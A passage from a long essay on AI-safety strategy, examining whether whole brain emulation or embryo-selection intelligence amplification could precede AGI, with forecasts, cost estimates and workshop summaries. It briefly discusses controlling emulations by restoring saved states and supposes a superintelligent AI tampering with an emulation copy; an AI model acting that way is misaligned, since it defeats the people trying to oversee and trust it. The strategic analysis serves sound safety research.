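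Emulations are also software, so their operators could start the same person many times from one saved state, see how she behaved in different situations, and copy her only if she proved reliable. They could also restore that state if her goals began to drift. Salamon acknowledged that this level of control was dystopian and that moral objections might rule it out.

The last part of the argument is about speed. Salamon said that the United States had been four years ahead of the next country in building the atomic bomb. If a project had the same lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a biological brain, its emulated researchers would experience 4,000 years before a rival caught up. In an ordinary race, a developer who stops to work on safety may lose, but this one could do thousands of years of safety work and still finish first.

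That would remove the main obstacle for plans that need many years of work in sequence. A theory that needs forty consecutive years of thought would take about two weeks, and Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years of work on Friendly AI would take between 18 and 55 days. Only the researchers' thinking would speed up, so a computer experiment that ran for a day would seem to them to take almost three years. Salamon counts this as an advantage in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for a conference talk. Researchers with plenty of time to think and comparatively slow computers would rely more on theory and less on brute force, and they could watch each step of a less humanlike AI more closely.

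The example assumes that the leader keeps its lead and uses it to work on safety. A rival who stole a copy of the emulation would gain the same speed, and the leader's government might prefer to use those 4,000 years to develop weapons.

### A second dangerous transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom found the case for emulation weaker than it first appears. According to Katja Grace's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 27*, he considered three supposed advantages. The first is that emulations might be easier to understand, because people know how human minds perform. But people know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and designers could deliberately make an AI easy to understand. The second is that emulations might inherit human values, but copying someone's values may take more precision than copying her ability to work, and many people are not very nice.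 The third is that emulation might bring slower change that is easier to control. Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect this, and he worried that slower change would leave several competing powers in charge.

His main objection was that emulation postpones the AI problem without removing it. AI can eventually become more powerful than any copy of a brain, so a world that survived the arrival of emulation would still face AI. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and that emulation carries 10 per cent. Developing emulation first is then safer only if it brings the later risk from AI below about 22 per cent. At that level, a 90 per cent chance of surviving emulation and a 78 per cent chance of surviving AI combine to about 70 per cent, the same as going straight to AI.

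Bostrom gave some reasons why emulation might make the later development of AI safer. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would be less far ahead of the minds trying to control it. The leading emulation project might also be able to develop AI without much pressure from rivals. He thought emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but was unsure whether it would reduce the total risk.

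Eth (2017) took a more favourable view in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that if a team of brilliant, ethical emulations thinking at high speed could not build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to. This argument is persuasive if somebody chooses the team for that purpose. But Eth conceded that once emulations became cheaper than human workers, employers would copy whoever was most profitable, and competing firms might treat safeguards as a luxury.

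Running emulations fast also has drawbacks. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also thought it looked comparatively safe if owners could protect their processors, but that it could destabilise relations between states if computing time were easy to steal. Salamon's example conflicts with this reasoning because it needs enough spare hardware for a thousandfold speed-up, and that hardware would make the change abrupt and a stolen copy more dangerous.

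### The objection about brain-like AI

Salamon was less certain about how planners could make emulation come first than about any other part of the argument. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which builds mathematical models of how nerve cells work. She thought outsiders could do little about hardware. Imaging lends itself to automation, and neuroscience seemed the most likely bottleneck, so more research funding might help there. But all three also help people build brain-like AI, and she did not know whether they would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more. She concluded only that accelerating brain research was "at least worth investigating".

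Bostrom and Eth call this brain-like AI "neuromorphic", meaning that it borrows some principles from the brain without copying any particular person. They considered it the most dangerous of the three routes to AGI, because it would be as hard to analyse as a brain but would lack human compassion. Eth argues that making a machine more brain-like makes it less safe at first, and that safety rises again only when the machine is close enough to a real brain to have a person's values.

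Brain-like AI would probably also come first, since it needs only some of the brain's working principles, while an emulation needs nearly all the details. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom wrote that emulation research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a mind. The 2008 roadmap had listed such spillover as a benefit, noting that partial results could be useful in AI. Its milestones include emulations of small pieces of nervous system, such as the retina. A more recent essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, mainly objects that researchers must produce partial emulations like these before a whole one, and that AI developers can use them.

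At a workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Sandberg and Randal Koene, who heads the pro-emulation foundation Carboncopies, replied that emulation research might not help AI much. They reasoned that it aims to reproduce how individual neurons behave and need not reveal the general methods by which the brain thinks. Eth proposed that planners favour tools that emulation needs more than brain-like AI does. His main candidate was nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living synapses. He thought emulation was unlikely without them, while brain-like AI could probably do without such detail.

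Both replies depend on what other people do with the results. Koene and Sandberg may be right that emulators need no theory of intelligence, but a detailed recording of a working brain would be very useful to someone looking for one. Eth himself expected the probes to benefit neuroscience in general.

The probability of spillover could decide whether the plan does more good than harm. Suppose the direct route still carries a 30 per cent risk, emulation followed by AI carries 19 per cent (10 per cent at each transition), and brain-like AI carries 50 per cent. A push for emulation then does more harm than good if it has more than about a 35 per cent chance of producing brain-like AI instead. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone can think emulation is much safer than the direct route and still have good reason not to fund it.

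In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) adds that planners confident that emulation will come first anyway should not hurry it, because a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. Hurrying emulation therefore makes most sense when the two technologies are expected to arrive at about the same time.

### What the planners advised

Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a workshop during MIRI's 2009 Singularity Summit, the "vast majority" of participants thought emulation would allow a safer entry to AGI. The poll shows what people close to the plan believed, but it is weak evidence that they were right. Salamon does not say how many people answered or how the question was worded, and people who attend such a workshop are unusually interested in emulation. Müller and Bostrom's survey suggests how much this kind of selection can matter. They asked which research approaches might contribute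 most to human-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46 per cent of participants at AGI conferences included emulation among their choices, but none of the highly cited AI researchers did.

The poll also covered only which order was safer. Two years later, another summit workshop considered whether to speed up emulation, and its best guess was that humanity should not. According to a passage from its report, quoted in a discussion of *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, the deciding reason was timelines, because work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare. One reader asked whether the same argument counted against speeding up ordinary AI research. It does, and it implies that a planner who could slow AI down should do that rather than speed up emulation.

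### How narrow the margin was

Even in 2008, the roadmap's dates left little time for emulation to come before AI. Bostrom had argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033, and he was still adding postscripts to the paper in March 2008. Under the roadmap's fastest estimates, a very well-funded project could produce an emulation before then, but only if scanning and neuroscience kept up with the hardware.

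Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, included all these requirements in one forecast. The model generates 100,000 possible futures. In each, emulation arrives when the last of the three necessary technologies is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In the model, hardware is ready in the year when a budget of between a million and a billion dollars buys enough computing power for the chosen level of detail, usually near level 5. Serious work on scanning begins within the next thirty years and takes about ten years. The time for neuroscience varies much more, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate it.

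If emulation is possible, the model puts its chance of arriving at 2.4 per cent before 2040, 25 per cent by 2053, 50 per cent by 2064 and 75 per cent by 2080. These figures exclude the fifth of the futures in which computers never become good enough. Sandberg warned that the forecast largely combines his own guesses. The median also depends heavily on the projected price of computing, and an older set of price data moved it to 2059. In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the assumption that prices would soon stop falling. But when Sandberg assumed a steady exponential fall instead, the median moved later, to 2115, because that curve follows the slower long-run trend and does not capture the faster progress after 2000.

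Experts at the time expected AGI considerably sooner than emulation, with even odds in the 2040s in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Fitting a smooth curve to the survey's median answers and treating the two arrival dates as independent gives emulation roughly a one in five chance of coming first, if it is possible. AI Impacts' 2016 survey was more encouraging for planners who wanted emulation first, since its date for AGI, 2061, was only three years before Sandberg's median for emulation.

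More money for brain research would have closed only part of this gap. In 56 per cent of Sandberg's futures where emulation succeeded, hardware was the last technology to arrive, so faster progress in scanning or neuroscience would not have brought emulation forward.

Salamon's example also fails if computing power is the last thing to arrive, because the leading project could at first afford only one emulation running at human speed. Even if the project kept upgrading for the same money at the rates in the roadmap, a four-year lead would give that emulation between 9 and 18 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. Spare hardware would be available from the start only if scanning or neuroscience came last. Emulation tends to arrive earlier in those cases, so they offer the best hope of beating AGI. But if neuroscience comes last, the final breakthrough may come suddenly, after years of little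 apparent progress, and cause the abrupt change that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid.

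## Can brain emulation still arrive in time?

Many people had begun to expect AGI sooner, so in May 2023 thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether a concerted effort could speed up brain emulation. Three years later, the leader of the field's main survey predicted that the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s, and possibly much later. Emulation will therefore probably come after AGI, unless governments halt AI development for a long time.

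### A revived plan

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies, organised the meeting. Sandberg, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap, chaired it with Foresight's chief executive, Allison Duettmann. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), earlier discussions had mostly assumed that emulation would take a long time, while the date of AGI was very uncertain. Once AGI seemed closer, some people wondered whether they could speed up emulation enough for software with human values to exist before AGI. The organisers thought this could work only if AGI did not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and the extra speed did not bring other risks or ethical problems.

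Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, suggested that people might upload a human brain within five years. He thought scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million, and that transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, could then learn how the brain's structure produces its activity. He wanted to practise on simpler brains first, and he acknowledged that it would be hard to capture how a brain changes as it learns.

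David Dalrymple of Oxford University planned for a scenario in which AI left about ten years to achieve brain emulation. He ruled out some popular methods, including electron microscopy with stained membranes, and preferred expansion microscopy. Technicians soak preserved tissue in a gel that swells until the synapses are visible under an ordinary microscope. Glowing antibodies would mark the receptor molecules at each synapse. Experiments on slices of human brain and small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue would show how such structures behave, and AI would use the scans to fill in the brain model's parameters.

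Other participants expected the work to take much longer. Renaud Jolivet, a cellular neuroscientist, objected that the plans left out glial cells, which surround neurons and contribute to the brain's computation. One working group hoped to include them and expected a complete model to take fifty years. There was also little money to speed up the work. Participants voted for the best projects, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

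A second workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024, drew about sixty people and focused on methods that might work within short AGI timelines. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes separate tracks for high-fidelity emulation, low-fidelity emulation and brain–computer interfaces. In one low-fidelity project, proposed in 2023, researchers would record video and audio throughout a mouse's life, train a neural network to act as the mouse did, and then scan the mouse's brain to check the match. The estimated cost was about $10 million. By 2024, Foresight had a prize programme for low-fidelity mouse emulation.

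This revision saves time, but it weakens the original argument for emulation, which was that a copy of a decent person would share that person's values. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it produces the same behaviour as the original, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. Similarly, a low-fidelity copy of a trusted researcher might act like her in familiar situations but unlike her once it had great power, which is when her character would matter most.

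### What neuroscientists can copy so far

Zanichelli and colleagues carried out the first survey on this scale since the 2008 roadmap. They assessed the three things an emulation needs: a map of the brain's wiring (a "connectome"), recordings of its activity, and a computer model that fits both. The table shows where things stood in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recorded at one time | What models reproduce |
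|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | Half the neurons | Basic movement |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | 80 per cent of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | A million neurons, about 1 per cent | Small pieces of cortex |
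| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Simplified neurons with largely guessed wiring |

Wiring maps have advanced faster than recordings because scientists make them from dead tissue, which they can slice and photograph for as long as they like. Recording requires a living animal, and light does not reach far into a brain. Even the worm is difficult to record, because its head swings so fast as it crawls that no current software can follow all its neurons. Scientists published its wiring map in 1986 but still have no faithful emulation, because the map shows which neurons connect but very little about how each one behaves. To set a model's parameters, researchers need wiring and activity from the same animal, and such data are extremely rare.

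This shortage of data holds emulation back more than any lack of computing power. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, estimates that the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Today's best mouse recordings cover a million neurons about 20 times a second. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay that accompanies the survey, says a full recording would need about 200 readings a second from every neuron. Recording a whole mouse brain at that rate would produce 700 times as much data as today's best mouse recordings, and a human brain 860,000 times as much. If data collection keeps growing at its historical rate, neuroscientists would be able to record a whole mouse brain in about 40 years and a human brain in about 85, unless physical limits stop them earlier.

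Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose that scientists collect every kind of data from worms, flies and fish, use it to learn rules that predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, and apply those rules to brains too large to record. Nobody yet knows whether the predictions will be good enough.

Several results in 2026 advanced this programme. In September, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026). It is the largest complete map so far, but a human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Their team at Google also released preliminary data that combine wiring and activity from a single zebrafish larva, the kind modellers most need. Another map traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with its body (*Local circuit loops within body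 control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, The Transmitter). It suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour, so a copy of the brain alone may leave out part of what produces behaviour.

The most widely noticed result was a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains why this is less impressive than it looks. The brain model includes about 140,000 neurons wired as in a real fly, but it controls the body through only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into steps. The team chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The virtual fly cannot learn, and it has no hunger or hormones.

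In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Outsiders question whether the plan is feasible or useful. Even if it succeeds, a model that only learns to reproduce recordings would be a simulation by the survey's definition, not the faithful copy safety planners wanted.

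### Costs and dates

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron must fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Mouse and human neurons are also larger and more complicated than those of the small animals. A person can need more than 40 hours to correct the computer's tracing of one mouse neuron.

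Automation is now reducing that labour. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years and that human corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since built PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts the correction work about eightyfold, and the non-profit E11 Bio has found a way to colour neurons differently so that software can distinguish them. Schons now thinks that these tools, combined with expansion microscopy, could produce a mouse map in about five years for $100 million.

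He expects a convincing emulation of a fly or a fish larva in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and would not be surprised if the mouse took ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives similar dates, but it draws on the same survey, so it adds little independent support.

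Costs would have to fall faster than they have in the past to meet Schons's date. From 1986 to 2024, the price per neuron halved about every five years. A budget of $30 billion would allow 35 cents per human neuron, and at the past pace of decline, the price would not fall that low until the late 2060s. Automatic correction could speed this up a great deal, but imaging would also have to become much cheaper. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process as much as the digital parts, because the work has dozens of sequential steps, many of them physical or chemical.

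Schons also expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will have to combine data from many people. Salamon wanted something different, since the safety plan depended on copying somebody whose character was already known. Copying an individual would be a further step, and Schons gives no date for it.

If a suitable emulation existed in 2048, the chance that it came before AGI would be less than one in four according to Scott Alexander's forecast and slightly better than even according to the expert panel's. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that emulation arrives on an optimistic schedule and is useful immediately.

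Schons first studied emulation mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, hoping that models built from human brains would share human values. He says the speed of AI development has made him less certain of this. He now expects the larger benefits to be in medicine and basic science, and continues the work for those reasons.

### What superintelligent help would change

AGI might also speed up emulation. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines how long emulation would take if superintelligent AI already existed, and whether emulation would still be useful. Most of the memo's figures are rough estimates made with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

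Scanning is the best understood part of brain emulation. With today's electron microscopes, scanning a human brain would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion if engineers can combine the sharpest current method with much faster optics, which nobody has done yet. A laboratory with 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers could then finish in one year. Even $4 billion is forty times what McIntyre suggested in 2023. AI could trace the neurons in the images at almost no cost, but the chemical preparation would still take at least several weeks.

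Scientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but they know much less about how neurons change as a brain learns. Over hours and days, connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish under the influence of genes, hormones and sleep. Most current models keep every connection fixed. According to the memo, a human copy of that kind would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, so it could not do years of alignment research. A copy with slightly wrong rules for how connections change might run for longer, but its moods, learning habits and personality might alter as a person's do under a drug.

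To find the right rules, laboratories would have to grow neurons, stimulate them, and examine them under many conditions. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million between $5 billion and $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, so this is the least certain part of the estimate.

The memo's schedule has three stages, which mostly have to follow one another:

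| Stage | Time with superintelligent help |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning and testing at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

The stages add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than twelve as a more realistic one. The first stage is slow because new neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. The mouse is necessary because scanning destroys the brain. If technicians later found that they had missed an important molecule, they could not scan the same brain again.

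Running each emulation would require 10,000 to 40,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of some 170 trillion synapses in memory. The lower figure assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested. Newer chips have more than three times as much memory, so each emulation would need fewer of them. But each chip would then have more neurons to update, which would slow the emulation unless the chips were also faster.

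Speed matters more to the safety plan than the number of chips does. The model must update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step may last 20 millionths of a second, and the neurons alone take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, each step may last only 10 millionths, which is too short to update the neurons. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed.

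At five times human speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give 20 years of thought instead of 4,000. Forty consecutive years of theoretical work would take eight years instead of two weeks, and Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years of work on Friendly AI would take 10 to 30 years. Better designs might raise the speed limit, but it would have to rise about two hundredfold to match her example.

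Emulated researchers would also be expensive. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation, each would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. That hourly cost is 40 to 200 times a senior professional's. A government that badly needed one trustworthy mind could afford that, but it could hire many human researchers for the same money, and AI systems would by then be cheaper than either.

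### Would partial emulations speed up AI?

Foresight's third condition was that hurrying emulation must not create new dangers. Critics think it would, because AI developers could use partial emulations long before a whole one existed. On this view, emulation research does harm until it completely succeeds, and a project that stalled halfway would have brought AGI nearer without producing a whole emulation.

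The brain's rules of learning are the clearest example of a dangerous partial result. An emulation without them is of little use, as the memo also concludes, but they are also what someone would need to build a new kind of AI that learns as efficiently as a person.

Machine learning makes this problem worse. When researchers cannot measure how some part of the brain works, they may train an artificial network to do its job, but it is much easier to make such a network competent than to make it human in every respect that matters. The resulting mind might resemble the person being copied for half a minute, then diverge as its artificial parts learned differently from the parts they replaced. McIntyre's and Dalrymple's proposals both relied on AI to fill gaps, so their shortcuts would have made the copy less trustworthy.

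A single secret project could in principle withhold its partial results until it finished. Critics doubt that a project this large could keep secrets for so many years, and even the news that a method works would help others imitate it.

A more promising reply is that mapping only the brain's connections may be safe. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of brain-like AI, argued that this mapping, called connectomics, looks beneficial from the standpoint of AI risk. A wiring diagram is somewhat like a list of the numbers inside a trained neural network. It could be essential for copying a particular brain, yet AI developers might learn little from it about how that brain learned. Scientists could therefore improve their maps without studying the rules of learning.

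The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, however. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other evidence. It produced the most complete account so far of how learning works in a vertebrate brain. The circuit is small and specialised, and nothing suggests that the study helped anyone build AI, but it shows that better maps can help people discover rules of learning. Some neuroscientists want such discoveries to improve AI, and the Allen Institute lists AI that learns more efficiently among the possible benefits of emulation.

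The memo replies that the effect on AI would be tiny, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day on average. Critics can accept this history but argue that neuroscience has contributed little because nobody has come close to emulating a brain, and that a project that did come close would contribute much more. An average over many projects, most of which achieve little, gives almost no information about the few that nearly succeed, and only those few could also have produced a useful emulation.

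The objection that brain research could hasten AGI becomes weaker as AGI gets closer by other routes, because the research has less time to affect when AGI arrives. But there is also less time to finish an emulation, so the weaker objection does not make the plan viable.

### Before AGI, after it, or during a halt

Only someone who expects AGI around the middle of the century or later can reasonably hope for emulation to arrive first. A very large increase in funding could change that, and the memo's author thinks that spending on the scale of the AI industry would bring emulation substantially nearer. But fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and a field that small could not spend even a billion dollars quickly, because it would have to train people and build laboratories. If AGI is less than five years away, he thinks extra money would barely help.

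After AGI, emulation becomes much more feasible but no longer solves the problem the planners wanted it for. If a superintelligent system designs the scanner, works out the rules of learning and writes the software, people must already trust that system not to tamper with the copy. They would need to have solved much of alignment, or found another way to control the AI, before the first emulation could help. The memo also expresses doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI whose makers had spent years testing it and could inspect its internal states. Emulations might still be valuable later, for example in working out what people would want after long reflection, but the memo leaves that question aside.

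That leaves a halt, during which MIRI's leaders would like people to pursue uploading. The memo's author also finds the case for emulation strongest here, but still thinks that paying for it in advance would achieve little. He imagines a halt that begins when AI is already powerful enough to help, so that building an emulation takes T = 12 months. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, then finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed in exactly those months. The probability of that is about

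Δ × h × e^(−hT)

The gain in the chance of finishing in time is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The author estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months, because AI would soon redo most of the work anyway. The money would then raise the chance of finishing in time by at most 0.9 percentage points. He also gives only a 1 per cent chance that emulations both prove useful and that countries agree to such a halt. He describes these inputs as very rough.

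Early investment would help much more if the halt began before AI could do most of the work. Suppose scientists would then need 25 years to finish, or 20 with earlier investment. If the halt has a 4 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 44 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting 25. The investment would therefore raise the chance of finishing in time by eight percentage points, about nine times the gain in the memo's best case. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that early work on emulation is worth most to people who expect a long halt to begin soon.

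Such a halt would also change the objection about partial emulations, because companies barred from training more capable AI could not immediately use what emulation researchers discovered. But the knowledge would still accumulate, and a learning method as efficient as the brain's might let a small group build AGI with few chips. A government that enforced the halt by controlling large data centres might not notice. Planners could reduce this risk by mapping brains first and postponing work on the rules of learning, but the emulation could not do any research until that work was finished.

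## What became of the plan to raise human intelligence first?

Like brain emulation, intelligence amplification relies on the hope that better minds than today's could solve alignment, but it doesn't require copying a brain. In the main version of the plan, parents would select or edit embryos so that their children had a good chance of becoming outstanding researchers. The children would then have to grow up, and the whole plan would take roughly 35 to 60 years from 2026, longer than most current forecasts allow. Even so, an organisation devoted to it opened in Berkeley in late 2024.

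### The threshold argument

In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, argued that below some level of intelligence people have almost no chance of building a safe AI. He thought humanity was only just clever enough to build a dangerous superintelligence. A safe one must also have acceptable goals, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if the same level of intelligence were enough to build it.

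If safe AI does need cleverer people, hiring more of today's researchers may not help, and they might build unsafe AI by accident. Dai gave the example of a safe AI that would take at least ten people with an IQ of 200 to build, in which case there would be little point in working on AI first. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more people on the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which he put at IQ 180 or above, while others tried to delay all significant AI work until those people had grown up and become alignment researchers.

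Dai also expected a failed attempt to raise human intelligence to be less terrible, because the future would probably still reflect some human values.

He presented all this as intuition, and one of his assumptions is a problem for the plan. He thought that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe AI rises with the builders' intelligence up to a point, then falls. If people have only just become able to build a dangerous AI, they are still where the risk is rising, and five or ten extra IQ points would make an accident more likely. Only a much larger gain would take them past the peak.

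### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser doubted that the threshold was so high, as his estimate of 50 to 150 years implies. If people with IQs of 130 to 170 could not solve the problem in that time, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill. He was not confident that either improves with IQ above about 140, because he knew too many people with very high IQs who would, for example, count it as a success if an AI simply made the world as complex as possible. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, planned to find out how much training could help, but it first had to grow a great deal.

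He worried mainly that a technique for raising intelligence would spread widely and speed up science and economic growth in general. He leaned, unhappily, towards the view that safe AI is more likely in a world that grows slowly. One reason, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), is that work on AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. MIRI thought one form of genetic selection might be the only method besides emulation strong enough to change the odds substantially, but it could not tell whether it would improve them.

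Keeping the technique secret and letting only alignment researchers use it would avoid this problem. Muehlhauser thought that would be very hard unless the technique had some drawback that only people devoted to the cause would accept, such as a 10 per cent chance of causing cancer. One reader suggested that MIRI could instead pay for genetic enhancement as an employee benefit, in the hope that its employees' children would grow up to care about alignment.

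Another reader thought it mattered more how often a team is right when it believes it has built a safe AI. A team of ordinary gifted people might be able to succeed eventually but likely to declare success too early, and there may be only one chance. This is a good reason to want cleverer researchers even if Dai's threshold does not exist. But it assumes that cleverer people are better at noticing their own mistakes, and Muehlhauser doubted that IQ would bring that kind of skill.

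### How much can embryo selection add?

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs, and the resulting embryos differ genetically as brothers and sisters do. A "polygenic score" adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain over a random choice, in IQ points, is roughly

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × m(n)

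Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people. The last term, m(n), is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the standard calculation of how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples and assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That corresponds to a genetic score that predicts half the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos then adds 11.5 points on average, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post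 about the paper. Choosing the best of a hundred would add only about 19, because each further embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

Existing scores are much weaker. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimates that selecting from ten embryos could add at most about nine IQ points, even with a score that captures everything common genetic variants can predict. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at six. It also reports that scores published in 2022 predicted only 4.9 per cent of the variation in IQ, which by the formula gives 2.7 points from five embryos. A 2019 study in *Cell* gave a similar estimate of 2.5 points.

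Even these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Some embryos die when frozen or fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry. After allowing for these losses in two groups of real patients, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates gains of only 0.4 and 0.7 points with the best genetic score available in 2016. Scores may also be less accurate within families than in the population. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* notes that part of their accuracy may come from links between genes and upbringing, which need not be the same among siblings as in the population.

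Companies sell such predictions anyway. Nucleus, a New York start-up, charges a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF to screen embryos for IQ and hundreds of health conditions. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another screening company, said an embryo's IQ prediction is "borderline nonsense" if parents look at it on its own. Nucleus replies that the science has advanced significantly, particularly for IQ.

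Dai wanted more people with extremely high IQs, and a small rise in the average can greatly increase their number. If IQ follows a normal curve, about one person in 20 million reaches 180. Adding 11.5 points to every child's expected IQ would make such people about fifty times as common. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that more than a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF. If a tenth did, there would be about six times as many. If the gain were 2.5 points instead, there would be only about 15 per cent more, and the United States would expect one such child about every five years, compared with every six years without selection. The normal curve may not be accurate for scores this rare, but selection with today's tests would not produce the generation of geniuses that Dai had in mind.

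Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They thought the effects could be much larger if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

### Stronger methods

With such eggs and sperm, a laboratory could breed several generations without waiting for each one to grow up. In "iterated embryo selection", which Shulman first described in 2009, technicians choose the embryos with the best scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought the new eggs and sperm could mature in six months or less. At six months a round, five rounds would take about two and a half years. They would add 58 IQ points if every round added as much as the first, but in practice the gains would shrink as selection used up the useful genetic variation.

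According to the reference entry *iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Parents may also be reluctant. A laboratory needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would share less DNA with the couple raising it.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* compares several other methods. The table gives its main estimates, with standard deviations converted to IQ points.

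| Method | What the laboratory does | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among hundreds of embryos | Grows many eggs from a woman's skin or ovary cells | 15–30 points | Making healthy eggs, and the cost of testing every embryo |
| Chromosome selection | Combines the eggs and sperm that carry the best chromosomes | About 30 points | Reading an egg or sperm without destroying it |
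| Editing | Changes individual letters of an embryo's DNA | Little per edit | Only a few edits are safe at once |
| Genome synthesis | Builds chromosomes from chemicals | The largest of all | About $1 billion for a full genome, and copying errors |
| Cloning | Copies the DNA of an outstanding adult | 45–60 points | Bans and taboos; very little research on humans |

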